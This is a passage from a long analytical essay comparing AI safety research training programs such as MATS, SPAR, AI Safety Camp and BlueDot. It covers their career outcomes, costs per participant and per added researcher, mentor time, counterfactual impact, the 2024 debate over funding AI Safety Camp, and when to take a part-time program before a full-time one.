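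The 72 replies came from 46% of alumni, so there were about 157 alumni. If none of the people who didn't reply were working on alignment, the share who were would fall from 78% to 36%, the same as for BlueDot's course. That assumption is almost certainly too pessimistic, but the estimate depends heavily on what the people who didn't reply are doing.

Some alumni were hard to classify. One was working on an AI Safety Camp project and had just finished a short introductory fellowship. Another was a postdoc in a different subject who thought about alignment in their spare time. Three people put themselves under "capabilities", meaning work that makes AI more powerful, but one described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic".

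Among the people who replied, 54% had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer.

The 2024 extension had a shorter follow-up, with MATS contacting 18 of the 36 participants about five months after the extension ended. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some related work, and three (17%) had no job. If none of the other 18 had found full-time safety work, the rate among all 36 would be 31%.

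Few of the 18 had an employer in the field. Six were doing independent research and four a PhD. MATS gives two figures for the share at established organizations, 6% and about 17%, which would be one person or three. Almost all participants had hoped to join a safety organization, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and succeeded. One person joined such a company, but in a role unrelated to safety.

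These people had completed both the main program and an extension, and three of the 18 were still unemployed. MATS called this a partial failure of its support for people leaving the program. Common problems were having no backup plan and finding it hard to move from supervised research to a job in industry. Some also lacked the necessary technical skills or research experience.

LASR Labs reports the highest rate, saying that 90% of alumni from earlier cohorts have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Their employers include the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and OpenAI. LASR also mentions alumni who kept working with their supervisors or do safety research in a PhD, and the 90% may include them. It doesn't give the number of alumni or say how long after the program it checked. The figure could also include people who have since left the field.

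Anthropic uses a much narrower definition, reporting that over 35% of participants from past cohorts later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. It says it has helped many others into full-time safety work elsewhere, so the total conversion rate must be well above 35%, but it doesn't give a number. If the 35% figure covered 200 participants, at least 70 would have joined Anthropic, nearly as many as Kairos found across all its programs and all employers.

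Unlike BlueDot, these three programs don't report how many participants were already working in AI safety when they arrived. Such people can make up a large share of a full-time program. They were eight of the 26 who finished ARENA's summer 2026 round. If a program had the same mix and all eight stayed in the field, 31% of its participants would count as going on to safety work even if no one else found a job in it.

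Programs also disagree about which jobs count as a success. LASR Labs cites a job on OpenAI's team for testing dangerous capabilities as a good outcome. AI Safety Camp's organizers consider positions at OpenAI harmful on balance and have serious concerns about other companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, though their list of alumni jobs includes one at OpenAI. By their standards, Anthropic's 35% could be a reason for concern.

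### The figures side by side

The rates in the table can't be used to rank the programs. The full-time programs mostly report higher rates, but they also admit more experienced people and use broad or unstated definitions. BlueDot's method is the closest to a common standard. After about two years, BlueDot checks everyone it offered a place and counts only full-time safety work. SPAR and MATS could now use this method for their 2024 participants.

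| Program | Format | What counts | People counted | Rate | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, editions 4–6 | Part-time | Plausibly turned toward AI safety research | 8 of 101 traced | 8% | Roughly 2–4 years |
| AI Safety Camp, editions 4–6 | Part-time | First publication on AI or AI safety | 21 of 101 traced | 21% | Roughly 2–4 years |
| AI Safety Camp, all editions | Part-time | Safety work or a side project | 17 of 24 who replied | 71% | Varies |
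| SPAR, Pathfinder and other Kairos programs | Mostly part-time | Full-time role at a core safety organization | About 80, total not given | n/a | Varies |
| TARA, 2025 | Part-time course | Fellowship or safety role | 9 of 15 tracked | 60% | Within 1 year |
| BlueDot, 2022 | Part-time course | Roughly full-time safety work | 123 of 342 offered places | 36% | About 2 years |
| ARENA, fourth round | Full-time course | Full-time safety role | 4 of 33 participants | 12% | None |
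| MATS, first four programs | Full-time | Job, internship or independent research | 72 who replied | 78% | Roughly 6 months to 2 years |
| MATS extension, 2024 | Full-time | Full-time safety work | 11 of 18 followed up | 61% | About 5 months |
| MATS, graduates before 2026 | Full-time | Working in AI safety or security | Not given | 75% | At least 7 months |
| LASR Labs | Full-time | Went on to work in AI safety or security | Not given | 90% | Not given |
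| Anthropic Fellows Program | Full-time | Full-time safety job at Anthropic | Past cohorts, number not given | Over 35% | Not given |

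## What each format adds, and at what cost

A program's contribution is the share of its participants who go into full-time AI safety work minus the share who would have done so without it. A program could send 90% of its participants into the field without changing anyone's career, if all of them were going there anyway. Programs can measure how many participants enter the field, but they can only estimate how many would have done so anyway, because they can't observe what the same people would have done without the program.

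### How a lower rate can win

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Full-time program | Part-time program |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per participant | $40,000 | $1,000 |
| In safety work after the program | 70% | 15% |
| In safety work without it | 50% | 7% |
| Added by the program | 20 points | 8 points |
| Participants per added researcher | 5 | 12.5 |
| Cost per added researcher | $200,000 | $12,500 |

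The full-time program has almost five times the part-time program's conversion rate, but it adds only two and a half times as many researchers per participant and costs 40 times as much per participant. It is the better use of money only if each researcher it adds is worth more than 16 times as much as each one the part-time program adds. That could be true, since some researchers found organizations or start new lines of work, but it needs a separate argument because conversion rates don't measure how much each researcher contributes.

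The cost per added researcher also depends heavily on how many participants would have entered the field without the program. If 65% of the full-time participants would have done so, each added researcher costs $800,000. If the part-time rate is 14% instead of 7%, the cost rises from $12,500 to $100,000. The part-time estimate is especially sensitive to errors in this rate because the program's effect is only eight percentage points.

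### What participants would have done anyway

At the start of its winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked participants what they would most likely be doing that winter if the program didn't exist (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues). Of those asked, 24% said they would be doing alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would be doing it with one. Another 21% would have been doing something else at a technology company, and 13% would have been taking classes.

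So up to 37% would have been doing alignment research that winter without MATS. Over two years the share would probably be higher, because some of the students and software engineers would have entered the field on their own, although some of the independent researchers might have run out of money and left. The invented 50% is therefore plausible for a program like MATS.

Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, sees another sign of a high baseline in an alumni survey where 30% said they would have done MATS for no stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have reached the field anyway, so the results MATS reports may reflect whom it selects rather than what it does for them. The inference is reasonable but loose, because willingness to attend MATS unpaid doesn't show how someone would have managed without the program. When Rocket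 and colleagues asked some alumni why they would have accepted so little, the answers included savings, a job to go back to, and the free housing and food.

Alumni have also estimated the program's effect on their publications. Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to Thomas-Walters, reported that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, but this figure doesn't show how many said "probably". Another 10% said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. MATS treats a later alumni survey, from 2025, as an upper bound on its impact because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to respond.

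Kairos believes that a large fraction of the roughly 80 people it traced to full-time jobs made the move mainly because of its programs. It bases this on surveys before and after each program, on how early it reaches people, and on the fact that many of them had not been in any other AI safety program. The last point is weaker than it looks, because someone who did SPAR and then found a job might, without SPAR, have done AI Safety Camp and found the same job.

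None of this compares participants with people who didn't take part. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist from outside the field, checked 17 programs, including MATS, LASR Labs, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published data on a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. In January 2024 Chris Clay, who had collected more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, publicly asked what share of those people would have entered AI safety without a fellowship. As far as Thomas-Walters could tell, nobody had answered by 2026.

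### Whether someone else would have taken the job

Even a program that changes a person's career may not add a researcher to the field. If an alumnus gets a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken, the employer is no better off. Thomas-Walters found no program that had published anything on this. The closest was a remark by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

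If half the researchers a program adds displace equally good candidates, the cost of each real addition doubles, to $400,000 and $25,000 in the invented example. The ratio between the formats stays at 16 unless displacement is more common in one of them, as it might be among full-time alumni, who compete for the best-known jobs. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* makes the same point about career changes generally, that one more good applicant for a highly contested role can be worth much less than it seems.

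Applicants may face competition for many roles. Thomas-Walters cites a review of the field's hiring needs by Weronika Żurek, who expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research programs in 2026. Żurek thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced operations staff and grantmakers, but does not list junior researchers among the shortages.

The 2025 alumni survey hints at how MATS helps. When asked what had made the difference, 32 people named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills make a person more useful wherever they end up. A résumé line or a reference mostly helps them get hired ahead of other applicants, though it can also save an employer weeks of searching, which has some value even if the same number of people get hired.

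### Money per participant

TARA, which has published a full account of its spending, spent 18,880 Australian dollars on its first round, or A$899 (just under US$600) for each of 21 participants. One more participant would have cost only A$382, because the biggest expenses, such as the teaching assistant, were fixed. But the organizers were volunteers or were paid from other grants, and both venues were free. TARA says the cost would otherwise be much higher. Its organizers think the model is 5 to 15 times cheaper than an in-person fellowship, rather than the 20 times or more that the first round suggests.

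AI Safety Camp gave donors four budgets for its eleventh edition. Each was lower than the real cost because the camp had about $21,000 left over from earlier years. The table adds that surplus back to each budget, assuming the camp would have spent it under any of the four plans.

| Plan | Donations sought | With the surplus | Projects | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal support, no full program | $15,000 | $36,000 | 10 | $3,600 |
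| Two organizers | $40,000 | $61,000 | 25 | $2,440 |
| Three organizers | $70,000 | $91,000 | 35 | $2,600 |
| Three organizers and stipends | $300,000 | $321,000 | 40 | $8,025 |

AI Safety Camp expected 40 projects to involve at least 150 people, or a little under four per project. At that team size, a full edition costs about $650 to $700 per participant without stipends and $2,140 with them. Like TARA, the camp is cheap partly because it pays its organizers little. The 25-project plan paid its two organizers $30,500 each. The lowest salary Kairos now advertises for a program manager is $140,000, more than twice the cost of the whole 25-project edition.

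When raising money for the 2026 MATS programs, Kidd put the cost of each additional participant at $40,800. That is 19 times what the camp would spend per participant with stipends and 63 times the per-participant cost of its cheapest full edition. The gap is much smaller per hour of research. On the earlier estimate of 444 useful hours at MATS and 91 at the camp, MATS spends about $92 per useful hour and the camp $7 to $24.

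The MATS figure is probably out of date. In autumn 2026, MATS offered participants a monthly stipend of $5,000 and a monthly computing budget of $8,000. For winter 2027, the amounts are $6,400 and up to $16,000. A participant who used the full computing budget for twelve weeks would cost about $62,000 before housing, food, travel and staff, though most presumably won't use all of it.

More generous terms can also mean fewer places. Before the winter 2023–24 program, MATS and its partner AI Safety Support lowered the stipend from $40 an hour to $30. Rocket and colleagues estimated that this paid for about 18 more participants, and they had heard of one person who was put off by the lower rate.

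If every MATS participant became a researcher who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, each added researcher would cost $40,800. At the low end of Arb Research's 5–10% range, AI Safety Camp would spend about $13,000 per added researcher without stipends and $43,000 with them. MATS certainly doesn't convert everyone, so if Arb's range is roughly right, it adds fewer researchers per dollar than the camp without stipends. The case for MATS has to be that its participants do better research, or start sooner, because of the program.

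Kidd's stated priority, acceleration, fits that case. If MATS brought every participant's research career forward by six months, it would pay about $82,000 for each extra year of research. But part-time programs can speed people up too. On AI Safety Camp's fundraising page, JJ Hepburn estimates a gain of at least 18 months from the camp, and Ariel Gil at least a year. If only one participant in 20 gained a year, the camp would pay the same $13,000 to $43,000 for each extra year. However, both were supporting the camp's appeal, and nobody knows whether one in 20 is right.

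SPAR doesn't seem to have published a cost per participant. Kairos deliberately kept the cost low, and in January 2026 a staff of three ran all its programs. Kairos has since raised $50 million for two years, grown to 12 people, and decided that SPAR should stop minimizing expenses such as computing. SPAR already lets projects apply for up to $30,000, or $7,500 per person for a team of four. That is more than three times what AI Safety Camp would spend on a participant, even with stipends.

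Whether the extra spending is worthwhile depends on how many more researchers it produces. If it raised the hypothetical part-time program's cost from $1,000 to $3,000 per participant and its effect from 8 to 10 percentage points, each additional researcher would cost $100,000. That is eight times the program's original average cost per researcher, but half the full-time program's.

### Mentors' time

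Programs use mentors' time as well as money, which leaves experienced researchers less time for research. In MATS's winter 2023–24 program, 95% of mentors said that taking one more participant would have slowed their own projects. Rocket and colleagues call mentor time the program's limiting constraint.

Part-time programs don't necessarily use less mentor time per participant than full-time ones. SPAR mentors give 2 to 10 hours a week to a project with about four participants on average, or 6.5 to 32.5 hours per participant over 13 weeks. A MATS participant gets at least an hour a week, or at least 12 hours over the full program. Many MATS mentors will give more, but a SPAR participant could easily take up as much mentor time while doing a quarter of the research.

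Adding those hours to the invented example makes the part-time program look worse. At 12 hours per participant, the full-time program uses 60 hours of mentoring for each researcher it adds, while the part-time program, at the middle of SPAR's range, uses about 240. The part-time program still costs $187,500 less per added researcher, so the full-time program is the better value only if an hour of a mentor's time is worth more than about $1,000. That is far too high for most supervisors, though some funders might accept it for the handful of people who lead the field's main research agendas.

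SPAR mostly looks instead for mentors with about the experience of a late-stage PhD student or a former MATS participant, and it accepts undergraduates as mentors only in exceptional cases. Its mentors' time is less scarce, and they get help with their own research in return.

AI Safety Camp relies on research leads instead of mentors, and its organizers help the leads improve their project plans. Linsefors argues that proposing and running one project is much easier than mentoring people in general, and that a lead's own work largely makes up for their inexperience. Leads put in more time than mentors would, but Linsefors says they are happy to because they get help with a project they already wanted to do.

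For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors applied to MATS and together asked for 223 participants, when MATS expected to have 80 places. A year earlier, it also had too little money to give mentors as many participants as they wanted. MATS therefore has enough researchers willing to mentor, but too few that it considers good enough. The size of that shortage depends on how much better it thinks its preferred mentors are than the people it turns down.

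MATS's winter 2023–24 survey gives an idea of what the research managers planned for SPAR might be worth. The median participant valued a research manager's help at $1,000 and the median mentor at $3,000. Multiplied by 63 participants and 20 mentors, that comes to $123,000, or about one salary at the rates Kairos advertises for general staff. Medians can't strictly be totaled this way, but they suggest that one manager for every 60 or so full-time participants roughly pays for itself. The ratio for SPAR might be quite different, because its participants work fewer hours and so have less to gain, while first-time mentors may need the help more than MATS's mentors did.

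### The 2024 dispute over funding AI Safety Camp

All of these considerations came up in the argument over the camp's January 2024 appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. People argued partly about the camp's papers, but mostly about what kind of program is worth paying for.

Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in the 2021–22 camp and later did MATS, thought that MATS had more impact, even in total, but that the camp was clearly worth continuing because it was "probably about ~50x cheaper". As head of Apollo Research, Hobbhahn has also said that the company almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. Another commenter multiplied the camp's estimated cost per new researcher by 50 and got $600,000 to $1.5 million for MATS, which seemed implausible. Linsefors explained that the 50 must refer to the cost per participant, which was $600 to $3,000 at the camp and, at a guess, $50,000 at MATS.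 Those figures give a ratio between 17 and 83.

Hobbhahn's argument works if money is what limits the field and if a MATS participant gains less than about 50 times as much as a camp participant. Neither condition is obviously true, but they are the right ones to debate.

Thomas Kwa, who also criticized the camp's publication record, argued that the camp probably no longer attracted the best people because MATS had become more prestigious, and that it might be using mentors' time badly. Kwa also objected to counting new researchers at all, because a few people produce most of the valuable research. Kwa argued that funders should instead ask how much research alumni go on to do and how valuable it is.

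Many people in the field believe that a few people matter most, and MATS gives this as a reason for its difficult application process. But this belief alone doesn't justify rejecting a cheap program. Suppose one MATS participant in 100 becomes an exceptional researcher because of the program, and one camp participant in 1,000 does. MATS then spends about $4.1 million for each exceptional researcher, and the camp spends between $650,000 and $2.1 million. For MATS to spend less than the camp per exceptional researcher, its participants would have to become exceptional because of the program more than 19 to 63 times as often as the camp's, depending on the camp's cost. Kwa's argument therefore works only if exceptional people are extremely rare in the camp, or if the camp makes no difference to them. Otherwise it has to rest on mentors, and the camp mostly doesn't use the mentors MATS wants.

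Linsefors replied that anyone who thinks only programs like MATS are worth running must believe that only the top people matter and that these programs never reject anyone worth accepting. Linsefors suspected that the first belief was wrong and called the second "kind of insane". MATS agrees with Linsefors about the second. Its stated policy is: "We'd rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant". It also describes the people it only just rejects as generally quite talented.

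Still, Linsefors overstates what a critic has to believe. Selection doesn't have to be perfect for the critic to be right. The good people it misses only have to be too few, or gain too little from the camp, to justify the money. Lawrence Chan's data, which Thomas-Walters cites under the name LawrenceC, suggest that they may not be so few. A senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior safety researchers and later rated them again. The average hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten, and the two people who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". This is only one person's judgment of 60 people, but if the best are that hard to spot, giving many people a cheap chance is a good idea.

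Oliver Habryka, the Long-Term Future Fund assessor who had found few of the 2023 projects promising, thought well of the fund's earlier grants to the camp. But the camp was starting to depend more on its research leads, so Habryka gave their quality extra weight and didn't rely on the camp's past record. This reasoning assumes that a funder can tell a good research direction from a bad one, and that people learn little from working on a bad one.

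Linsefors disputed both claims. When the argument resumed during the next fundraiser, in 2025, Linsefors said that the camp accepts so many kinds of projects that any funder would dislike most of them, but that funders would disagree about which ones. Linsefors added that even a mediocre project would teach people more than they would learn alone. Lucius Bushnaq, an alumnus who had given the camp €5,000, had looked briefly at the 2024 projects and thought they were no worse on average than those from 2022, when established mentors led them. Chris Leong, a former lead and a supporter of the camp, was closer to Habryka's view and wanted more filtering, because newcomers can't be expected to judge projects for themselves.

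Peter Barnett, who took part in 2021, argued that someone who is 80% sure that only top talent matters, and gives 20% to the view that casting a wider net is useful, should probably still support the camp because it costs so little. In the invented example, if the part-time program has only a one-in-five chance of working as described, its expected cost per added researcher rises from $12,500 to $62,500, still less than a third of the full-time figure.

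That reasoning fails if a program might do harm, because a low price doesn't make the harm smaller. Barnett also raised the possibility of harm, and mainly worried that some of the camp's advocacy projects could make people concerned about AI safety look careless or uninformed. Remmelt Ellen, the organizer responsible for those projects, replied that each had a carefully limited scope. Barnett thought the camp was probably good on balance.

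The camp survived, with $65,500 from donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from people who recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But potential donors kept treating each other's reluctance as evidence. Kwa had estimated a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for refusing. A year later Austin Chen made a small donation but not a larger one, partly because he was confused about why others weren't keener. Some of those others may have been relying on Habryka's assessment of a single edition, which could therefore have been counted several times.

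### Comparisons that could separate format from selection

Any program that turns away good applicants could compare people who barely got in with people who barely missed out, as suggested earlier for SPAR. The full version of this method is a regression discontinuity design, which uses everyone's application scores and looks for a jump in outcomes at the cut-off. Thomas-Walters proposes it for AI safety programs, with full-time safety work 18 months after the decision as the main outcome. Much of the data is on LinkedIn, and programs already have the scores, though they would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis to use them this way.

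The difficulty is sample size. In summer 2026 MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list. Comparing them with the 63 lowest-ranked people who got offers would probably detect a rise from 50% to 74%. To have a good chance of detecting the hypothetical rise from 50% to 70%, MATS would need about 90 people in each group, which would take two rounds. For a part-time program that raised the rate from 7% to 15%, each group would need roughly 240. SPAR is now large enough for that, but each of its mentors decides separately whom to accept, so it has over a hundred cut-offs instead of one. Thomas-Walters suggests pooling data from several programs.

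Some people on the waiting list will have joined Astra, LASR Labs or SPAR instead. Comparing the list with MATS participants can still show what MATS adds, since people would also join those programs if MATS didn't exist. But if most people on the list joined another full-time program, MATS could appear to add nothing even if full-time programs as a group add a great deal.

Drawing places by lot would give a cleaner comparison, because chance alone would decide who gets in. A reader of the audit suggested doing this among the best applicants for one MATS round. Kidd thought the results wouldn't be worth it. In Kidd's view, AI may match human abilities within a few years, so every cohort counts, and slightly worse choices could waste the best mentors' time. Those mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own participants. The results would also take 6 to 18 months.

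These are real drawbacks, but a lottery doesn't have to cover everyone. Mentors could pick their clear favorites as usual and fill only the last few places by lot, from applicants they find hard to tell apart. Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded small research grants by lot among applications that pass a quality threshold. Small organizations can run randomized trials too. Malengo, a charity that helps Ugandan school leavers study in Germany, is running one of its own program. *Malengo Impact Model Update, Fall 2025* (Haushofer and Nerland, 2025) reports that participants were earning $843 a month more in their first year, adjusted for purchasing power.

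No AI safety research program appears to have run either kind of study. The closest example Thomas-Walters found was a 2024 survey by Fodor and Tidmarsh, which compared changes over time in people who went to effective altruism conferences and people who didn't. The conferences' admissions process could have supplied a comparison group, but Fodor and Tidmarsh didn't use it. The method is routine in other fields. Researchers have applied it to early-career science grants and to a start-up accelerator, which also uses numerical scores to admit competitive cohorts.

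Measuring what MATS and SPAR each add would still not fully separate the effects of the formats, because the people at MATS's cut-off differ from those at SPAR's. Separating them requires similar people in both formats. MATS could offer a randomly chosen half of its waiting list a part-time online project with one of the would-be mentors it had no room for. Comparing the two halves would give the effect of part-time research on people who almost got into MATS. Comparing the half without an offer with the people just above the cut-off would give the effect of the full-time program on nearly the same group. At AI Safety Camp's costs, 32 part-time places would total between $21,000 and $68,000, at most the price of two more MATS participants. One round would be too small to give a clear answer, but MATS now runs three a year.

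Even then, the results would apply only to people near the cut-off. If Kwa is right that a few exceptional people account for most of the value, a program's value depends mainly on how much it helps them, and most of them are probably well above the cut-off. The effect on them could be larger than at the cut-off, or it could be close to zero because they are also the people most likely to succeed without a program.

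## Moving from part-time to full-time

A part-time program can lead to a full-time one. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* recommends doing them in that order to anyone who wants a full-time job as a technical AI safety researcher.

| Step | Examples | Time | What it should provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short course | BlueDot's introductory courses | 5–6 days each | An overview of the field and first contacts |
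| Technical training | ARENA, ML4Good, hackathons | 3 days to 5 weeks | The engineering skills that mentors expect |
| Part-time program, often more than one | SPAR, AI Safety Camp, MARS | About 3 months each | A first strong result, ideally a paper at a leading conference |
| Full-time program | MATS, LASR Labs, Astra | 3–5 months | Stronger results and readiness for a research job |

MATS gives similar advice, suggesting SPAR for research experience and ARENA or ML4Good, a week-long bootcamp, for technical skills.

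### What each step adds

The *Roadmap* says that a BlueDot certificate improves someone's chances at other programs, but what they learn on the course may help more. MATS asked its summer 2026 applicants to put AI risks in order and scored each answer against a reference ordering. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants who scored in the top fifth and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth, according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* The number of kinds of earlier involvement made almost no difference. Understanding the field therefore seems to matter more than having taken part in many activities, although people who answer such a question well probably have other strengths too.

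Technical training fills different gaps for different people. A physicist may know how to design an experiment but have written little code, while a software engineer may never have chosen a research question. The *Roadmap* recommends ARENA to both if they haven't worked with transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Many mentors assume that participants know ARENA's material. SPAR advises people interested in policy to collect good writing samples, for example by choosing an AI policy topic for a class paper.

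A part-time program should produce a result that other people can judge. The *Roadmap* gives such results much more weight than a line on a résumé. It ranks a paper at a leading conference above one at a lesser conference, and both above a preprint or a LessWrong post. Being first author also counts for more. MATS found that an applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal in the application across its cohorts.

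A mentor can also write a reference. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization were good enough for a mentor to rank, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. Part of this gap exists because the second group includes applicants who left or failed before giving any references. Among applicants who gave at least one, the figures are 19.6% and about 9%. People who know safety researchers well enough to ask for a reference also tend to be stronger applicants, so the effect of the reference itself must be smaller than the remaining gap. In addition, many SPAR mentors are PhD students who don't work at a safety organization.

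The third benefit is that part-time participants can find out whether the work suits them before they give anything up. A few evenings a week can't fully test this, because they see less of the long stretches of failed experiments that full-time research involves. Full-time positions test it better but require giving up more. In *how i made my career choices*, a researcher describes spending about a year and a half trying different kinds of work, including MATS, an extension and a job at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

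### Who should skip steps

The *Roadmap* advises people who already have both research and engineering skills, such as a machine learning researcher with several publications, to apply only to the most selective full-time programs or directly for jobs. Another three months at 10 hours a week would give them little they don't already have.

In August 2026 MATS announced a full-time Residency of 6 to 24 months, with up to 30 places a year. Its Bridge track is for academics and industry researchers from neighboring fields who need time to build a record in AI safety, but it doesn't take people who are new to research.

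Beginners can skip steps too. SPAR doesn't require research experience, according to *SPAR Spring 2026*, so someone with a skill that a project needs could start there without doing a bootcamp first.

### People who have made the move

Andy Arditi, who began the work on refusal in SPAR and finished it in MATS, is the best-known example. Naci Cankaya, who has a master's degree in physics, also went from SPAR to MATS. Cankaya studied AI hardware and its supply chains with a different mentor in each program and now works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. Both kept the same subject when they went full-time, so they didn't have to learn a new one.

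Marius Hobbhahn went from AI Safety Camp to MATS and then founded Apollo Research. But Hobbhahn also did a PhD in machine learning, and might have done just as well without the camp.

Other people have gone from part-time programs to jobs without a full-time program in between. Skylar, who now works at MATS, spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team and changed careers in 2025 after taking BlueDot courses and attending AI Safety Camp. Chris, a research manager at MATS, had worked at Google for 12 years and was a SPAR mentor. Chris already had a PhD in neuroscience, so mentoring a project was a more natural way in than joining one.

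MATS publishes these stories to attract applicants and introduce its staff, so they are weak evidence of how common the routes are. The public profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships are better evidence. Of the 218 people from MATS, 33 (15%) had done another fellowship first. Thirteen people had done both MATS and SPAR, and nine both MATS and AI Safety Camp. At most 22 people, or 10% of those from MATS, therefore moved there from one of these two part-time programs, and the number is lower if any of them did MATS first or did all three.

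Some people may leave an unpaid program off their profiles, and SPAR was too new or too small to have supplied many people to the early MATS cohorts. The share has probably risen since. Still, most people in MATS seem to have got in without doing either of the two largest part-time research programs. The *Roadmap*'s order may be good advice for people who can't get into MATS yet, but it doesn't describe the route most participants took.

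MATS tried to collect better figures in its summer 2026 application form, but the form had a bug. It asked applicants who said they had done a research program which course they had taken, and asked those who said they had taken a course which research program they had done. The names of programs are therefore reliable only for people who had done both.

These figures also don't show what share of SPAR participants go on to MATS. Kairos may soon be able to find out. It is piloting Talent Commons, a database of program participants and job applicants who have agreed to be listed. Kairos started the database because programs had no good way to tell each other about promising people, and hopes to use it to track what programs achieve.

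### Where people get stuck

The *Roadmap* estimates that moving into AI safety takes several months if all goes well, and a year or more in the median case. People may spend much of that time in repeated part-time programs.

One part-time round is often too short to produce a paper for a leading conference. Suppose such a paper takes three junior authors 15 to 20 hours a week for four months, or about 260 to 350 hours each. A round at 10 hours a week gives each participant 130 hours, so by this rough estimate the paper would take two or three rounds. SPAR runs two rounds a year, so the third would end more than a year after the first began.

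A team of four usually has one first author, so the other three may need another project to match the record of a typical full-time participant.

Some projects also fail. If each round has a one-in-three chance of producing a strong result, a person who does three rounds has about a 30% chance of finishing without one, after 390 unpaid hours. They have to get into the program again for each round, unless their team continues with the same project.

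Full-time programs have far fewer places than part-time ones. SPAR now takes about 1,000 people a year, while MATS makes about 120 offers in each of its three annual rounds, or 360 a year. If every SPAR participant applied to MATS and nobody else did, fewer than four in ten would get an offer. They actually compete with thousands of other applicants, many of whom have never done a part-time program.

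Applying again is worthwhile for some people. In summer 2026, 49% of returning applicants reached the mentors in MATS's experimental track, compared with 31% of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* However, those with little chance had probably given up instead of reapplying.

Some people do another fellowship after a full-time program. About 11% of the 647 people from the nine fellowships did so, and at ERA, one in five did.

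People who get stuck on research could look at other work in the field. In April 2026, Kairos argued that the largest shortage was now of generalists (people who can run programs, manage staff and start projects) rather than researchers. MATS has since added a track for founders and people who want to build up the field. Someone with years of management experience and one mediocre research project may have a better chance of getting a generalist job than a research position.

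### Leaving a job

For people with a salary, the hardest step may be resigning. Kairos, which runs short in-person workshops, believes they are the best way it knows to move people who have already learned about AI safety into full-time work. In 2026 it took over the Global Challenges Project, a workshop series on AI safety and biosecurity, and expected to hold six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November.

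Kairos has an interest in this conclusion, since it was hiring people to expand the workshops, and it doesn't say how many participants changed jobs afterward. It also runs SPAR, though, and has little reason to make its own research program look worse. The idea is plausible because an employee can attend a workshop without resigning and meet people who have already made the change. But anyone who gives up several days for a workshop may have been about to resign anyway.

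Kairos could test its view without turning anyone away by randomly assigning suitable applicants to an early or a late workshop, then counting how many in each group had left their jobs before the late workshop began. About 90 people per group across the series would be enough to detect a large effect.

Grants can help with the loss of income. The *Roadmap* recommends them to people who are considering leaving a job to work on the transition full-time, and names one from BlueDot and one from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that also funds Kairos. A grant can pay for several months of study or research, but it doesn't come with a job afterward or a mentor.

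Grants are a poor fit for some people with families to support. One product manager in finance, who had two young daughters, spent about 18 months looking for a way into AI safety. The family could accept a large pay cut but needed a steady income, which ruled out grants and short-term positions. The manager sent ten applications without getting an interview and did a BlueDot project in the evenings before getting a staff job at MATS.

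### Try it first or apply directly?

Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* calculates the value of applying directly as the chance of getting in, multiplied by how much more the place is worth than the applicant's alternative, minus the cost of applying. It then adds £10 for what the applicant learns from the process.

It gives two invented cases. An undergraduate with a 2% chance of a place values it at £15,500, including the stipend, and would otherwise earn £3,000. A 2% chance of gaining £12,500 is worth £250. Subtracting £80 for four hours of work and adding the extra £10 makes applying worth £180. A professional with a 10% chance values the place at £17,500 but has a job that pays £16,000 over the same period. A 10% chance of gaining £1,500 is worth £150. Subtracting £180 for three hours of work and adding the same £10 leaves a loss of £20. The professional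 is five times as likely to get a place, but would gain much less from it because of the salary they would give up.

A reader objected that many applicants have almost no chance while a few have a very good one, so they learn little from the average acceptance rate. The reader also thought that repeated rejections could discourage people. Pivotal replied that the time spent in the program matters more, because it is over 100 times as long as the time spent applying.

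Pivotal's model doesn't include the risk that someone leaves a job for a program and then finds that research doesn't suit them. A part-time trial can reduce that risk. The following numbers are invented, except for the stipend and the hours.

An engineer who takes home $10,000 a month gives up about $11,000 by joining a three-month program that pays $6,400 a month. If the work turns out to be a bad fit, finding another job takes three more months and costs another $30,000 in lost pay, for a total of about $40,000.

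A trial takes 130 hours, which at $30 an hour comes to $3,900. It also delays the move by six months. If the work suits the engineer, they would pay $1,000 a month to avoid that delay, or $6,000 in total. Of the engineers who are a bad fit, three out of four find out through the trial.

If *q* is the chance of a bad fit, the trial saves an average of 0.75 × $40,000 × *q* and costs $3,900 + $6,000 × (1 − *q*). At a 40% chance of a bad fit, it saves $12,000 and costs $7,500, so the trial is worth doing. At 20%, it saves $6,000 and costs $8,700, so the engineer should apply directly. The savings equal the cost at about 28%.

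| Person | Cost of a wrong move | Cost of a six-month delay | Trial is worth it if the chance of a bad fit is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who would have to resign | $40,000 | $6,000 | 28% |
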